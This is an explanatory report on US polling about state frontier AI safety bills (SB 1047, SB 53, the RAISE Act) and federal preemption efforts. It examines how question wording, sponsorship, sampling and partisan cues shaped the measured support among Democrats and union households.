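# Democratic and union-household opinion on state frontier AI bills and federal preemption

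## The bills, the preemption fight and how to read the polls

A frontier AI bill puts duties on the developers of the most capable and expensive AI models, chiefly to prevent catastrophic harm. In 2024 and 2025, the Democratic legislatures of California and New York passed three such bills: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and the RAISE Act in New York. From 2025 on, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration, later joined by a few Democrats, tried to override such state laws through federal action. Pollsters asked voters about both the state bills and federal preemption, mostly for organisations with a stake in the results, and mostly reported majorities for regulation. Democratic politicians were less united on regulation than the voters polled, and it is unclear whether their own voters' opinions influenced them.

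### Three state bills

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, passed the legislature on 29 August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The bill barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The state attorney general could hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the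 Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In those cases the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or at least $10 million for any model above the main threshold, and it rose to 30% for a repeat violation. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected chiefly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

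SB 53 was Wiener's second try, and a much lighter bill than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the July 2025 version, describes a "light-touch" bill that prescribes no particular safety standard but requires developers to publish whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in the final law, for breaches such as failing to publish, failing to report or misleading the public. But the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. This is the main difference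 from SB 1047, which could have made a company liable if it released a model carelessly and the model hurt people. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a law that both protects the public and helps the industry.

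The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) changed more after passage than either California bill did. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 fell between SB 1047 and SB 53 in strictness. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a safety protocol, gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky deployment, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and aligned most of the text with SB 53, but kept the 72-hour deadline. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

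These changes matter for the polls because respondents can only react to the bill as the interviewer describes it. Someone who told a pollster in mid-2025 that she supported the RAISE Act was approving a stronger bill than the one New York enacted. SB 53 also changed. The Assembly committee's July 2025 amendments would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but that requirement did not become law. As of June 2026, Illinois's frontier AI measure, then awaiting the governor's signature, was the only one among those of California, New York and Illinois to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

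### The attempts at federal preemption

Federal preemption means that a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans wrote into the 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws and put no federal safety rules in their place. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

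In November 2025, Republican leaders in the House tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the defence authorization bill, which attracts unrelated riders because Congress passes it every year. President Trump publicly backed the idea, but members of both parties objected, and the leaders had dropped it by early December.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband programme. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. None of this is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency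 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. No court had settled the point by the end of November 2026, and Colorado rewrote its law before a judge could rule on the suits against it. Federal pressure could still work without a statute. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican frontier AI bill there, and the bill died in that chamber.

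The federal proposals of 2026 offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bill from Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pairs safety duties for large frontier developers with preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk, according to her office's summary. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper noted that its frontier provisions borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws. Twelve days later 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called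 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They expected the industry to use the freeze in court against many kinds of state measures.

Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In some respects it went further than the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists yearly independent audits for large developers, penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the targets of that clause. Trahan's office stressed that states would keep authority over child safety,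 privacy, consumer protection and procurement. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to build.

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and has not become law. On 19 November 2026, after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, Trahan published a new summary that reverses the preemption clause. Under this "floor preemption", state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would stand, and only weaker ones would be preempted. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Trahan has not released the full text. On 2 December, Keith (2026),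 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without a comprehensive federal law.

"Do you support federal preemption of state AI laws?" has meant at least three different things. In mid-2025 it meant no state rules and no federal ones. In July 2026 it meant a federal ceiling, with national duties that states could not exceed. By November it could mean a federal floor, which states could exceed. A voter can consistently oppose the first, accept the second and like the third, so a poll about the 2025 moratorium is poor evidence of what the same people would think of the FRONTIER Act.

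### What a poll number contains

*Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reports two surveys, one in each sponsor's district. The Massachusetts survey reached 637 likely voters on 19 and 20 May, with a margin of error of 3.9%. The California survey reached 866 on 14 and 15 May, with a margin of error of 3.3%.

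A likely voter is someone the pollster expects to vote, usually because the person says so or has a record of voting. Pollsters define the term differently, and likely voters tend to be older and more partisan than adults overall. A topline is the result for the whole sample, such as the 63% in Trahan's district who opposed what the release calls her efforts to weaken existing laws on catastrophic risk. A crosstab is the same result broken down by group, such as Democrats or union households. The release gives toplines but no crosstabs, which is common, so it doesn't show what Democrats think.

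The margin of error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be from the true figure because of random sampling. If a pollster picks n people at random, then in 95 samples out of 100 the result will fall within about 0.98/√n of the true figure when opinion is evenly split, and closer when it is lopsided. That gives 3.9 points for 637 people and 3.3 for 866, which match the margins in the release. Crosstabs, the results for subgroups, have larger margins because they rest on fewer people. If a poll of 1,000 people includes 150 from union households, the margin for that group is 8 points, and the margin on the gap between two groups of that size is about 11. A reported six-point gap in support between Democrats or union households and other respondents can therefore easily be noise.

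The formula also doesn't cover every kind of error. Many polls now use an online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys, often for small rewards. Some firms recruit their panels by random invitation, but many take whoever signs up, and the formula assumes a random sample. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the electorate on traits such as age, sex, education and past vote. This works fairly well for elections, but less well if people who join online panels also have unusual views about technology, and the margin of error doesn't measure that bias.

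Wording distorts results more than either. A sponsored poll is one that an organisation supporting or opposing the policy has paid for or written. The Tech Oversight surveys clearly qualify, since the group had already led more than 40 organisations in urging Trahan to reject any deal that covered state AI laws. Its interviewers also finished their calls about two weeks before the draft bill became public, so respondents were almost certainly judging a description rather than the bill's text. If the question referred to "weakening" protections, as the press release does, it probably drew more opposition than a question about "one national standard" would have. Sponsors also decide whether to publish, so published polls probably lean towards results their sponsors liked. That is a reason to compare polls from opposing sponsors, and to give most weight to results that hold even when the question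 is worded to favour the other side.

A union household is one in which the respondent or someone they live with belongs to a union, so the category includes a unionized nurse's husband who has never paid dues himself. Pollsters like the category because it gives them more respondents than union members alone, but its figures don't measure members' opinions, much less union leaders' positions.

A self-identified Democrat is someone who tells a pollster they are a Democrat, and some pollsters also count independents who say they lean Democratic. A registered Democrat is listed as one on the state's voter file. Many people are one but not the other, and some states do not register voters by party. The difference matters to a politician who fears a primary because registration can determine who may vote in it. In New York, only registered Democrats can vote in a Democratic primary for state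 office or Congress, whereas in California every voter gets the same primary ballot and the top two candidates advance regardless of party.

### Support is not constraint

Even if the polls are right and most Democrats wanted these bills, it doesn't follow that their support constrained politicians. Public opinion constrains politicians when they change what they do because they expect voters to punish them otherwise. Large majorities can exist for years without constraining anyone if the subject ranks low among voters' concerns or if voters never learn how their representative voted.

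To conclude that public opinion constrained a politician, one would need evidence that the politician knew what voters thought, feared a penalty for crossing them, and changed course as a result. Knowledge is the easiest to document, since advocates send their polls to the relevant offices and to the press. Fear is harder to document because politicians rarely admit to it, so the evidence has to come from their circumstances, such as a primary challenger who has taken up the issue, or from what aides tell reporters. To establish a change of course, one needs an earlier statement, vote or draft that shows what the politician would otherwise have done.

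Even with all that evidence, a politician's actions can have more than one explanation. Newsom vetoed one frontier bill and signed the next, but the second bill had dropped the liability for harm, so he may have held the same view throughout. Trahan moved from a freeze on state laws to a floor within six months. In that time she had faced a hostile poll in her own district, the letter from the state lawmakers, criticism from advocacy groups and an election that put her party in charge of the House, and the order of events doesn't show which of these changed her position. Constraint can also be real but leave almost no trace, because a politician who fears the voters enough may never propose the unpopular thing. Open defiance is easier to interpret. If a Democrat opposes or weakens a bill knowing that the party's voters support it, and goes on to win the next election comfortably, then constraint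 in that case was weak or absent, whatever the topline poll numbers were.

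## Polls on SB 1047: how wording and sponsor changed the answer

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 at least nine times between May and September 2024, and support ranged from 28% to 80%. Opinion can't have changed that much in one summer. Few voters can have known much about the bill, so most were judging the pollster's short description, which an organisation that supported or opposed the bill had usually helped write. Among Democrats, published support ranged from 50% to 90%.

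### Polls from the bill's supporters

The earliest poll asked the question that was easiest to support. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) polled 800 likely California voters by phone and online between 18 and 22 May. It described a proposal to make companies test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before release. If testing showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it didn't. Support was 77% overall, 82% among Democrats, and 73% among both Republicans and independents. The question did not mention costs, the new state office that the bill then proposed, or any opposition to the proposal. After respondents heard more about the core provisions, overall support rose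 to 82%.

The firm's memo does not name a client. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risks, had commissioned the poll. The Center co-sponsored SB 1047. In California's legislature, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill and often helps write it.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, did tell respondents that the bill had opponents. In *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, AIPI describes part of its mission as using public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians through web panels on 9 July. Respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused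 catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". They then read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering" and expected red tape, an exodus of companies from California, and the worst damage to small and open-source developers (those who publish their models for others to use and modify). Respondents supported the bill by 59% to 20%. Democrats supported it by 71% to 10% and wanted Newsom to sign it by 66% to 7%.

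That question included the opponents' case, and even put it last, but presented it less favorably than the supporters' case. The supporters' case named specific disasters in a calm tone, while the opponents' case included an insult to the other side. The description that came before both cases also encouraged a yes, because few people will defend a company that skipped precautions and caused a catastrophe.

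AIPI gave a margin of error of 5.2 points, though a simple random sample of 1,000 would have one of 3.1. Heavy weighting probably explains the difference. The 1,000 answers carried about as much information as 355 random ones, and if Democrats made up half the sample, their own margin was around seven points, far smaller than their lead of 71 to 10. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made the poll public two weeks later in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) and called the support "broad and overwhelming".

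AIPI's *Poll* of 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August found 65% in favour of the bill and 25% opposed, with support at 72% among Democrats. Opposition had grown almost as much as support, while the undecided share had fallen from about 21% to 10%. Among people who took a side, the share in favour slipped from 75% to 72%. Most of the survey dealt with amendments proposed by the AI company Anthropic. Voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would oversee compliance, by 56% to 16%, but legislators replaced it with a nine-member board, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024).

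The American Prospect reported that another AIPI poll in late August found 70% support. In a press release on the California State Senate website after a floor vote, Wiener, the bill's author, claimed that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support".

### The Chamber of Commerce's poll

One poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), found more opposition to SB 1047 than support, with 46% of likely California voters opposed, 28% in favor and 26% neutral. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August. Respondents read that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people said such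 rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question included no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety.

Just before this question, respondents were told that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, when the state had about 18 million jobs in total. They were then asked how important it was for California to lead the industry. Someone who has just agreed that leadership matters will find it awkward to support a bill that supposedly drives leading companies away.

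Rosenblatt's memo, like the May memo for the other side, doesn't name a client. The American Prospect treats the survey as the California Chamber of Commerce's poll but doesn't say outright who paid for it. The Chamber promoted the result just before the final floor votes and got it into Politico's California newsletter, which many people in Sacramento politics read. It published the full results only later that day. The newsletter mentioned that other polls had very different results.

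Critics immediately attacked the wording. Wiener called it the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen, about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was badly biased and that it was surprising to see only 46% opposed after such a push. Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign call that spreads an attack disguised as a survey, while Rosenblatt's was a real survey with a loaded question. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the text of the bill and pointed to the passages on financial penalties.

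That defence is right about the size of the fines but wrong about who would pay them. The maximum penalty was at least $10 million, and more for a repeat violation, so "tens of millions" was possible. But the bill covered companies that spend over $100 million to train one model, which few people would picture as "small startup companies". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the provisions that opponents misdescribed. There was a serious argument that startups would suffer indirectly if large developers stopped releasing models that smaller firms build on, but the poll instead described a direct fine on small firms, which the bill did not contain.

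The May question was as one-sided as the August one, and both deserve criticism for it, but the May description was incomplete while the August description was partly false. The memo gives no party breakdown, so it doesn't show how many Democrats turned against the bill after reading only the opponents' version.

### Polls from September

After the legislature passed SB 1047, another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, hired the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,136 registered voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) describes the bill in nearly the same words as the May poll, including the power grid and "reasonable safeguards", and again gives no argument against it. Overall, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. Democrats supported it by 85% to 7%. The crosstabs, unlike AIPI's for July, include union households,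 where support was also 78%. They contain only 49 independents, which suggests that YouGov counted people who lean towards a party as members of it.

The next question asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no "not sure" option, and respondents chose "sign" by 80% to 20%. So of the ten points who had been unsure, about two moved to "sign" and eight to "reject". Democrats split 90% to 10%. Later in the survey, respondents learned that the bill would also set up a publicly owned computing centre for companies and researchers, and support for signing fell to 72% overall and 85% among Democrats. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) leads with the 80% result, the highest of the three, and omits the 72% result.

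The same press release cites a poll of Latino voters in which 75% supported the bill. BSP Research interviewed 902 Latino voters in California, in English or Spanish, for the Latino Community Foundation (2024). Two charitable foundations paid for the poll, and neither was involved in the fight over SB 1047. Respondents preferred Harris to Trump by 60% to 28%, so the sample leaned Democratic but was far from entirely Democratic.

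Academics had the least at stake of the groups that polled on SB 1047. In USC's *State poll* (2024), a joint project with two California State campuses, 56.9% of 1,685 likely California voters supported the bill and 14.7% opposed it. They answered between 12 and 25 September, and the universities published the results the day after Newsom's veto. In its announcement, the university said the bill would make developers of advanced AI "adopt safety measures", but it didn't give the exact question or a party breakdown. Support was about 20 points lower than in the May poll and the national one. Opposition was also low, and more than a quarter of these voters took no side.

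### Agreement bias and opinions formed on the spot

Some people say yes to almost anything an interviewer proposes, out of politeness, boredom, or a sense that there must be a good reason for it. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It gets worse when people know little about the subject and when the question gives them no reason to say no. Both were true of the May poll and the national one. The standard check is to ask half of the sample about the opposite proposal and see whether people agree with that too.

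AIPI's July survey had no such check, but it comes close to demonstrating the problem. After the main question, which included an argument against the bill, the same respondents judged eight parts of the bill one at a time, with no arguments attached. Democrats had supported the whole bill by 71% to 10%. Without the opposing argument, they supported "safety measures" to prevent hazardous capabilities by 83% to 1%, liability for catastrophic harm by 80% to 3%, and an emergency shutdown by 79% to 3%.

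Agreement bias can't fully explain the results, because people who agreed with everything would have agreed with every part equally. Democrats' support was 68% for the new state division and 64% for a public computing platform. They were responding at least partly to content, and they liked safety rules better than new institutions. The 83% figure therefore measures support for safety rather than for SB 1047.

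People also form opinions during the interview itself. A voter who has never thought about AI liability will still answer a question about it sincerely, using whatever the last few sentences brought to mind, but she might answer differently next week. The July survey illustrates this. Among Democrats, 71% supported the bill, but only 56% thought their own representatives in the legislature should vote for it. Opposition stayed at 10%, while "not sure" rose from 19% to 34%. Some supporters found they had no view when the question moved from a description of the bill to an actual vote.

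Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, this time without a "not sure" option, and 65% of Democrats chose "just right". Many of them must have belonged to the third who had just been unsure how their representatives should vote. A middle option attracts people who have no opinion. (The survey also asked whether support for the bill would help a legislator at the next election, which is a question about punishment and reward more than about the bill.)

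The answers still have some value, because voters judge most legislation on a brief description, and a politician who votes against a bill may have to defend that vote to people who know little else about it. But the polls measure how people react to one description of SB 1047, and opponents with money can give voters a different one.

### A question written with a critic

AIPI's September poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, was meant to settle the argument about wording. Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a persistent critic of the bill. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters through web panels on 13 and 14 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. According to AIPI, the collaboration followed criticism of the earlier polls.

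Ball had spent the summer disputing what those polls supposedly proved. *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* challenges Wiener's claim that the vast majority of Californians backed the bill and only a loud minority opposed it. Ball pointed to opposition from hundreds of academic researchers, most startup founders, the venture capital industry, the big technology companies and senior Democrats in Congress. But these opponents are a tiny part of the electorate, so even if they were right about the bill, their views don't show what voters thought. Ball's argument against the bill itself is a stronger challenge to the polls, because respondents heard little or none of it. He thought the bill's liability rules would make it too risky to release powerful models openly, and so would gradually end open-source AI at the frontier. Respondents to the May poll didn't hear that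 argument, and those in the July poll heard half a sentence of it, after the line about fear mongering.

The joint question described SB 1047 the way an opponent would. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance, create "a new state board to regulate these AI models", and let the attorney general sue over violations. In the question, opponents argue that the bill could centralise power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they consider essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. Supporters argue that future models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and that California must make sure developers take precautions. The table compares this question with the four others whose wording is public.

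| Poll in 2024 | Case for the bill | Case against the bill | All, support to oppose | Democrats, support to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Prevents catastrophic harm through "reasonable safeguards" | None | 77%, opposition not given | 82%, opposition not given |
| AIPI, July | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Red tape, lost companies, harm to small developers, "fear mongering" | 59% to 20% | 71% to 10% |
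| Rosenblatt, August | None | Fines on startups, bureaucrats, lost jobs | 28% to 46% | Not given |
| Economic Security Project Action, September, national | Prevents catastrophic harm through "reasonable safeguards" | None | 78% to 12% | 85% to 7% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Centralised power, harm to open-source AI | 62% to 25% | 68%, opposition not given |

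The wording that a critic helped write hardly changed the main result. Overall support was three points higher than in July and support among Democrats was three points lower, both well within sampling noise. Support was 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans. The comparison is imperfect because the September sample was of likely voters and two months of publicity had passed, but it is evidence against the idea that AIPI's earlier majorities came mainly from slanted questions.

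The slant did affect the answers to a different question, asked in all three AIPI surveys, about whose arguments people agreed with more. In July and August, with the "fear mongering" version, 16% sided with the opponents. In September, AIPI gave the opponents a stronger case, saying that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that lawmakers should deal with present harms, and that long-term risks were a national matter. This time 28% sided with the opponents and 54% with the supporters. Among Democrats, the opponents' share roughly doubled, from 11% in July to 24% in September, while the supporters' share fell from 69% to 61%.

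Supporters of the bill treated the joint poll as definitive. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, their account of the campaign, dismisses the Chamber's poll as biased and attributes the 62% to 25% result to fair wording. The wording was mostly fair, but a few things in the question helped the bill, such as its official title, which contains the words "Safe and Secure Innovation", and the placement of supporters' arguments last. The question also hurt the bill by not telling respondents that it covered only models costing over $100 million, which would have reassured people worried about small firms.

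The survey also helps to explain one of the Chamber's other results. Rosenblatt had found that voters thought AI policy was "best addressed" at the federal rather than the state level, by 51% to 25%. AIPI and Ball asked instead whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, or leave AI to the federal government to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Voters favored California taking the lead by 47% to 34%. A voter can give both answers if she prefers federal action but doesn't want to wait for Congress.

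### Pelosi, Breed, Musk and the unions

The same respondents then learned who supported and who opposed the bill. The listed supporters were most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and SEIU California, the state's branch of the Service Employees International Union. The critics were former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organisations, and many AI startups and investors. Overall, 48% sided with the supporters, 33% sided with the critics, and 19% were unsure. Democrats sided with the supporters by only 50% to 32%.

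The 50% Democratic support on the question with the names is the weakest Democratic result in any SB 1047 poll with a published party breakdown. Democrats were 15 points more favourable than Republicans on both the plain question about the bill and the question about arguments, but only three points more favourable once the names appeared. Between the last two questions, Democratic support fell from 61% to 50%, while Republican support went from 46% to 47%.

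A partisan cue, meaning information about which party or politicians back a proposal, works as a shortcut. A Democrat who has no firm view of AI liability but already has an opinion of Nancy Pelosi can reasonably suppose that Pelosi has looked into the matter. If the third question had changed Democrats' answers only because it contained stronger arguments against the bill, one would expect Republicans to move as well, but they didn't. This is fairly good evidence that Democrats' opinions on the bill depended partly on who else supported or opposed it.

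Pelosi and Breed may not have caused the drop, because the arguments changed along with the names. In the third question, critics warned about burdensome rules, vague language and harm to startups instead of concentrated power. Supporters no longer mentioned biological weapons, and promised that the bill would protect the public and keep California at the forefront of innovation. Dropping biological weapons, the most frightening argument, might have reduced Democratic support by itself.

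Musk, the best-known person on the supporters' list, had endorsed Trump that July. Some Democrats may have been reacting against him rather than following Pelosi, and some Republicans may have followed him, which would have hidden any support the new arguments lost among Republicans. SEIU California and the Democratic majority in the legislature presumably made Democrats more likely to support the bill. With so many names on both lists, a single question can't show how much each one affected the answers.

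A pollster could have isolated the effect of the names by splitting the sample at random, giving everyone identical arguments, and showing one group no names, another only Pelosi and Breed, and another only Musk. AIPI and Ball instead asked one sample a series of questions in which several things changed at once, so their result strongly suggests that the names affected answers but is a poor measure of how much.

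### How many Democrats supported the bill

The joint poll gives the only usable estimate of Democratic support. In it, 68% of Democrats favoured the bill on the plain question and 61% did when given arguments for and against, with about a quarter siding with the opponents. The supporters' polls reported 82%, 85% and 90%, but the Democrats in them heard only one side. The Chamber's poll can't set a lower limit because it has no figure for Democrats and described a bill that didn't exist.

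The USC poll allows a rough check on the joint poll. In the five polls with a party breakdown, Democrats' support for the bill was 5 to 12 points higher than support among all respondents. In USC's sample of likely voters, 57% were in favour, so if the same gap held there, Democratic support would have been between 62% and 69%. That is close to the joint poll's result, though the method is too rough for the closeness to mean much. Still, the two polls had different sponsors and samples, and both suggest that between three-fifths and two-thirds of California's Democratic voters supported SB 1047 when they heard arguments from both sides with no names attached.

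The 50% to 32% result may have been the more realistic one for a Democratic politician deciding what to do in September 2024. Pelosi and eight California Democrats in Congress had already publicly opposed the bill. Any voter who followed the issue closely enough to punish a politician over it would probably have known that the party's leaders disagreed.

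## Polls on SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law, drew far less polling than the bill Newsom vetoed. Only one poll that named the RAISE Act seems to be public, and no pollster appears to have asked Californians about SB 53 by name. Democrats' views on SB 53 can therefore only be inferred from questions about parts of the law, about AI rules in general, and about a similar bill in Massachusetts a year later.

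### One poll on the RAISE Act

*NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reported that 84% of New York's registered voters supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. Support was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters. Beacon Research, the polling firm Matthew Shelter heads, interviewed 1,002 people online from 15 to 20 May 2025. Shelter gives a "credibility interval" of 3.5 points, which some pollsters report instead of a margin of error when their sample isn't random.

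His article came out on 9 June, days before the legislature passed the bill, on Empire Report, a New York political news site. A note at the end marks it as "sponsored content", so someone presumably paid to place it there, but Shelter doesn't say who, or who paid for the survey. The intended readers are easier to identify. Shelter has long polled for the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democrats, and his article tells legislators that the RAISE Act "pays political dividends". It is safest to treat this as a sponsored poll from the bill's side. (Shelter has also worked with the unions SEIU and AFSCME, but he gives no figure for union households.)

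Shelter describes the bill without quoting the question. He says it requires companies developing "the most advanced AI systems" to test for catastrophic risks before release and, if the tests find serious threats, to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. David Binder Research's 2024 question on SB 1047 followed the same sequence and also included "reasonable safeguards" and the example of a power grid going down. The main change is that "automated criminal activity" replaces biological weapons. The new phrase also appears in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, so it probably came from the bill's supporters.

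If respondents read roughly this description, they read a supporter's summary that mentioned no drawbacks or opponents. It leaves out the fines of up to $30 million and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Democrats had backed SB 1047 by 82% and 85% after reading nearly the same sentences, so the 87% mostly shows that the description draws about as much support in New York as it did elsewhere. In California, Democratic support was about 70% when the question included the opponents' case. Nobody published a similar test for the RAISE Act, but a similar drop would still have left a large majority of Democrats, around 70%, in favor.

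Some of Shelter's other figures are hard to reconcile with the 84% total. He reports support of 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. White and Black voters make up roughly three-quarters of New York's electorate, so a total of 84% would require support from fewer than half of the voters outside these three groups, many of them Asian American. That is far below the support in any group he lists. One of the figures may be wrong, or the weighting may have been unusual. The regional figures, from 82% in the suburbs to 87% in New York City, fit the total.

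Beacon also asked how a candidate's support for the RAISE Act would affect people's votes. Shelter reports that 64% of voters would be more likely to vote for the candidate and 4% less likely. So at least 20% of voters supported the bill but didn't say they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who did, even though saying so committed them to nothing. Only 60% thought the bill would make families safer, so many people supported it without expecting that benefit.

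Shelter reports no such question about Governor Hochul. He gives only her job approval, 54% to 41% overall and 70% among Democrats, and suggests that the RAISE Act is another popular measure she could help deliver. Her approval can't have depended on a bill that the legislature hadn't yet passed. It is useful mainly as a check on the sample. A Siena poll taken the same week put her approval at 50%, according to WSKG's *New Yorkers like some of Hochul's policies but aren't enthusiastic* (2025), and the gap is within the two polls' combined error. Beacon's respondents don't look politically unusual, so the 84% is more likely due to the question than to the sample.

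Supporters quoted that number to Hochul when they urged her to sign. She then proposed replacing the bill's text with exact wording from the weaker California law, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The poll is little help in judging whether the 84% would have objected. Beacon's respondents approved of tests and safeguards in general terms, and Shelter reports no question that compared a stronger version with a weaker one, so a governor could sign a weakened bill and still claim to have given those voters what they asked for.

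### What Californians answered instead

In 2024, both sides used polls to influence legislators and Newsom. SB 53 caused a smaller fight. It dropped the liability that companies had most disliked, and Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. That may be why nobody seems to have published a poll on SB 53, though a sponsor could have paid for one and kept the result private.

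Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025), in *Carnegie California AI Survey*, asked the closest question. YouGov surveyed 1,601 California adults for them between 27 June and 24 July 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work, but the survey team kept sole control of the questions. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that the government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and produce a detailed plan for preventing harm, including 57% who agreed strongly. The paper's discussion of this result gives no figure for Democrats.

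The question also combines two policies. SB 53 is mostly about the plan, which a company must publish, while the testing requirement is closer to SB 1047. Someone who wanted mandatory tests but didn't care about published plans would still have agreed. Asking people to agree with a single statement can also produce the agreement bias that inflated some of the SB 1047 results.

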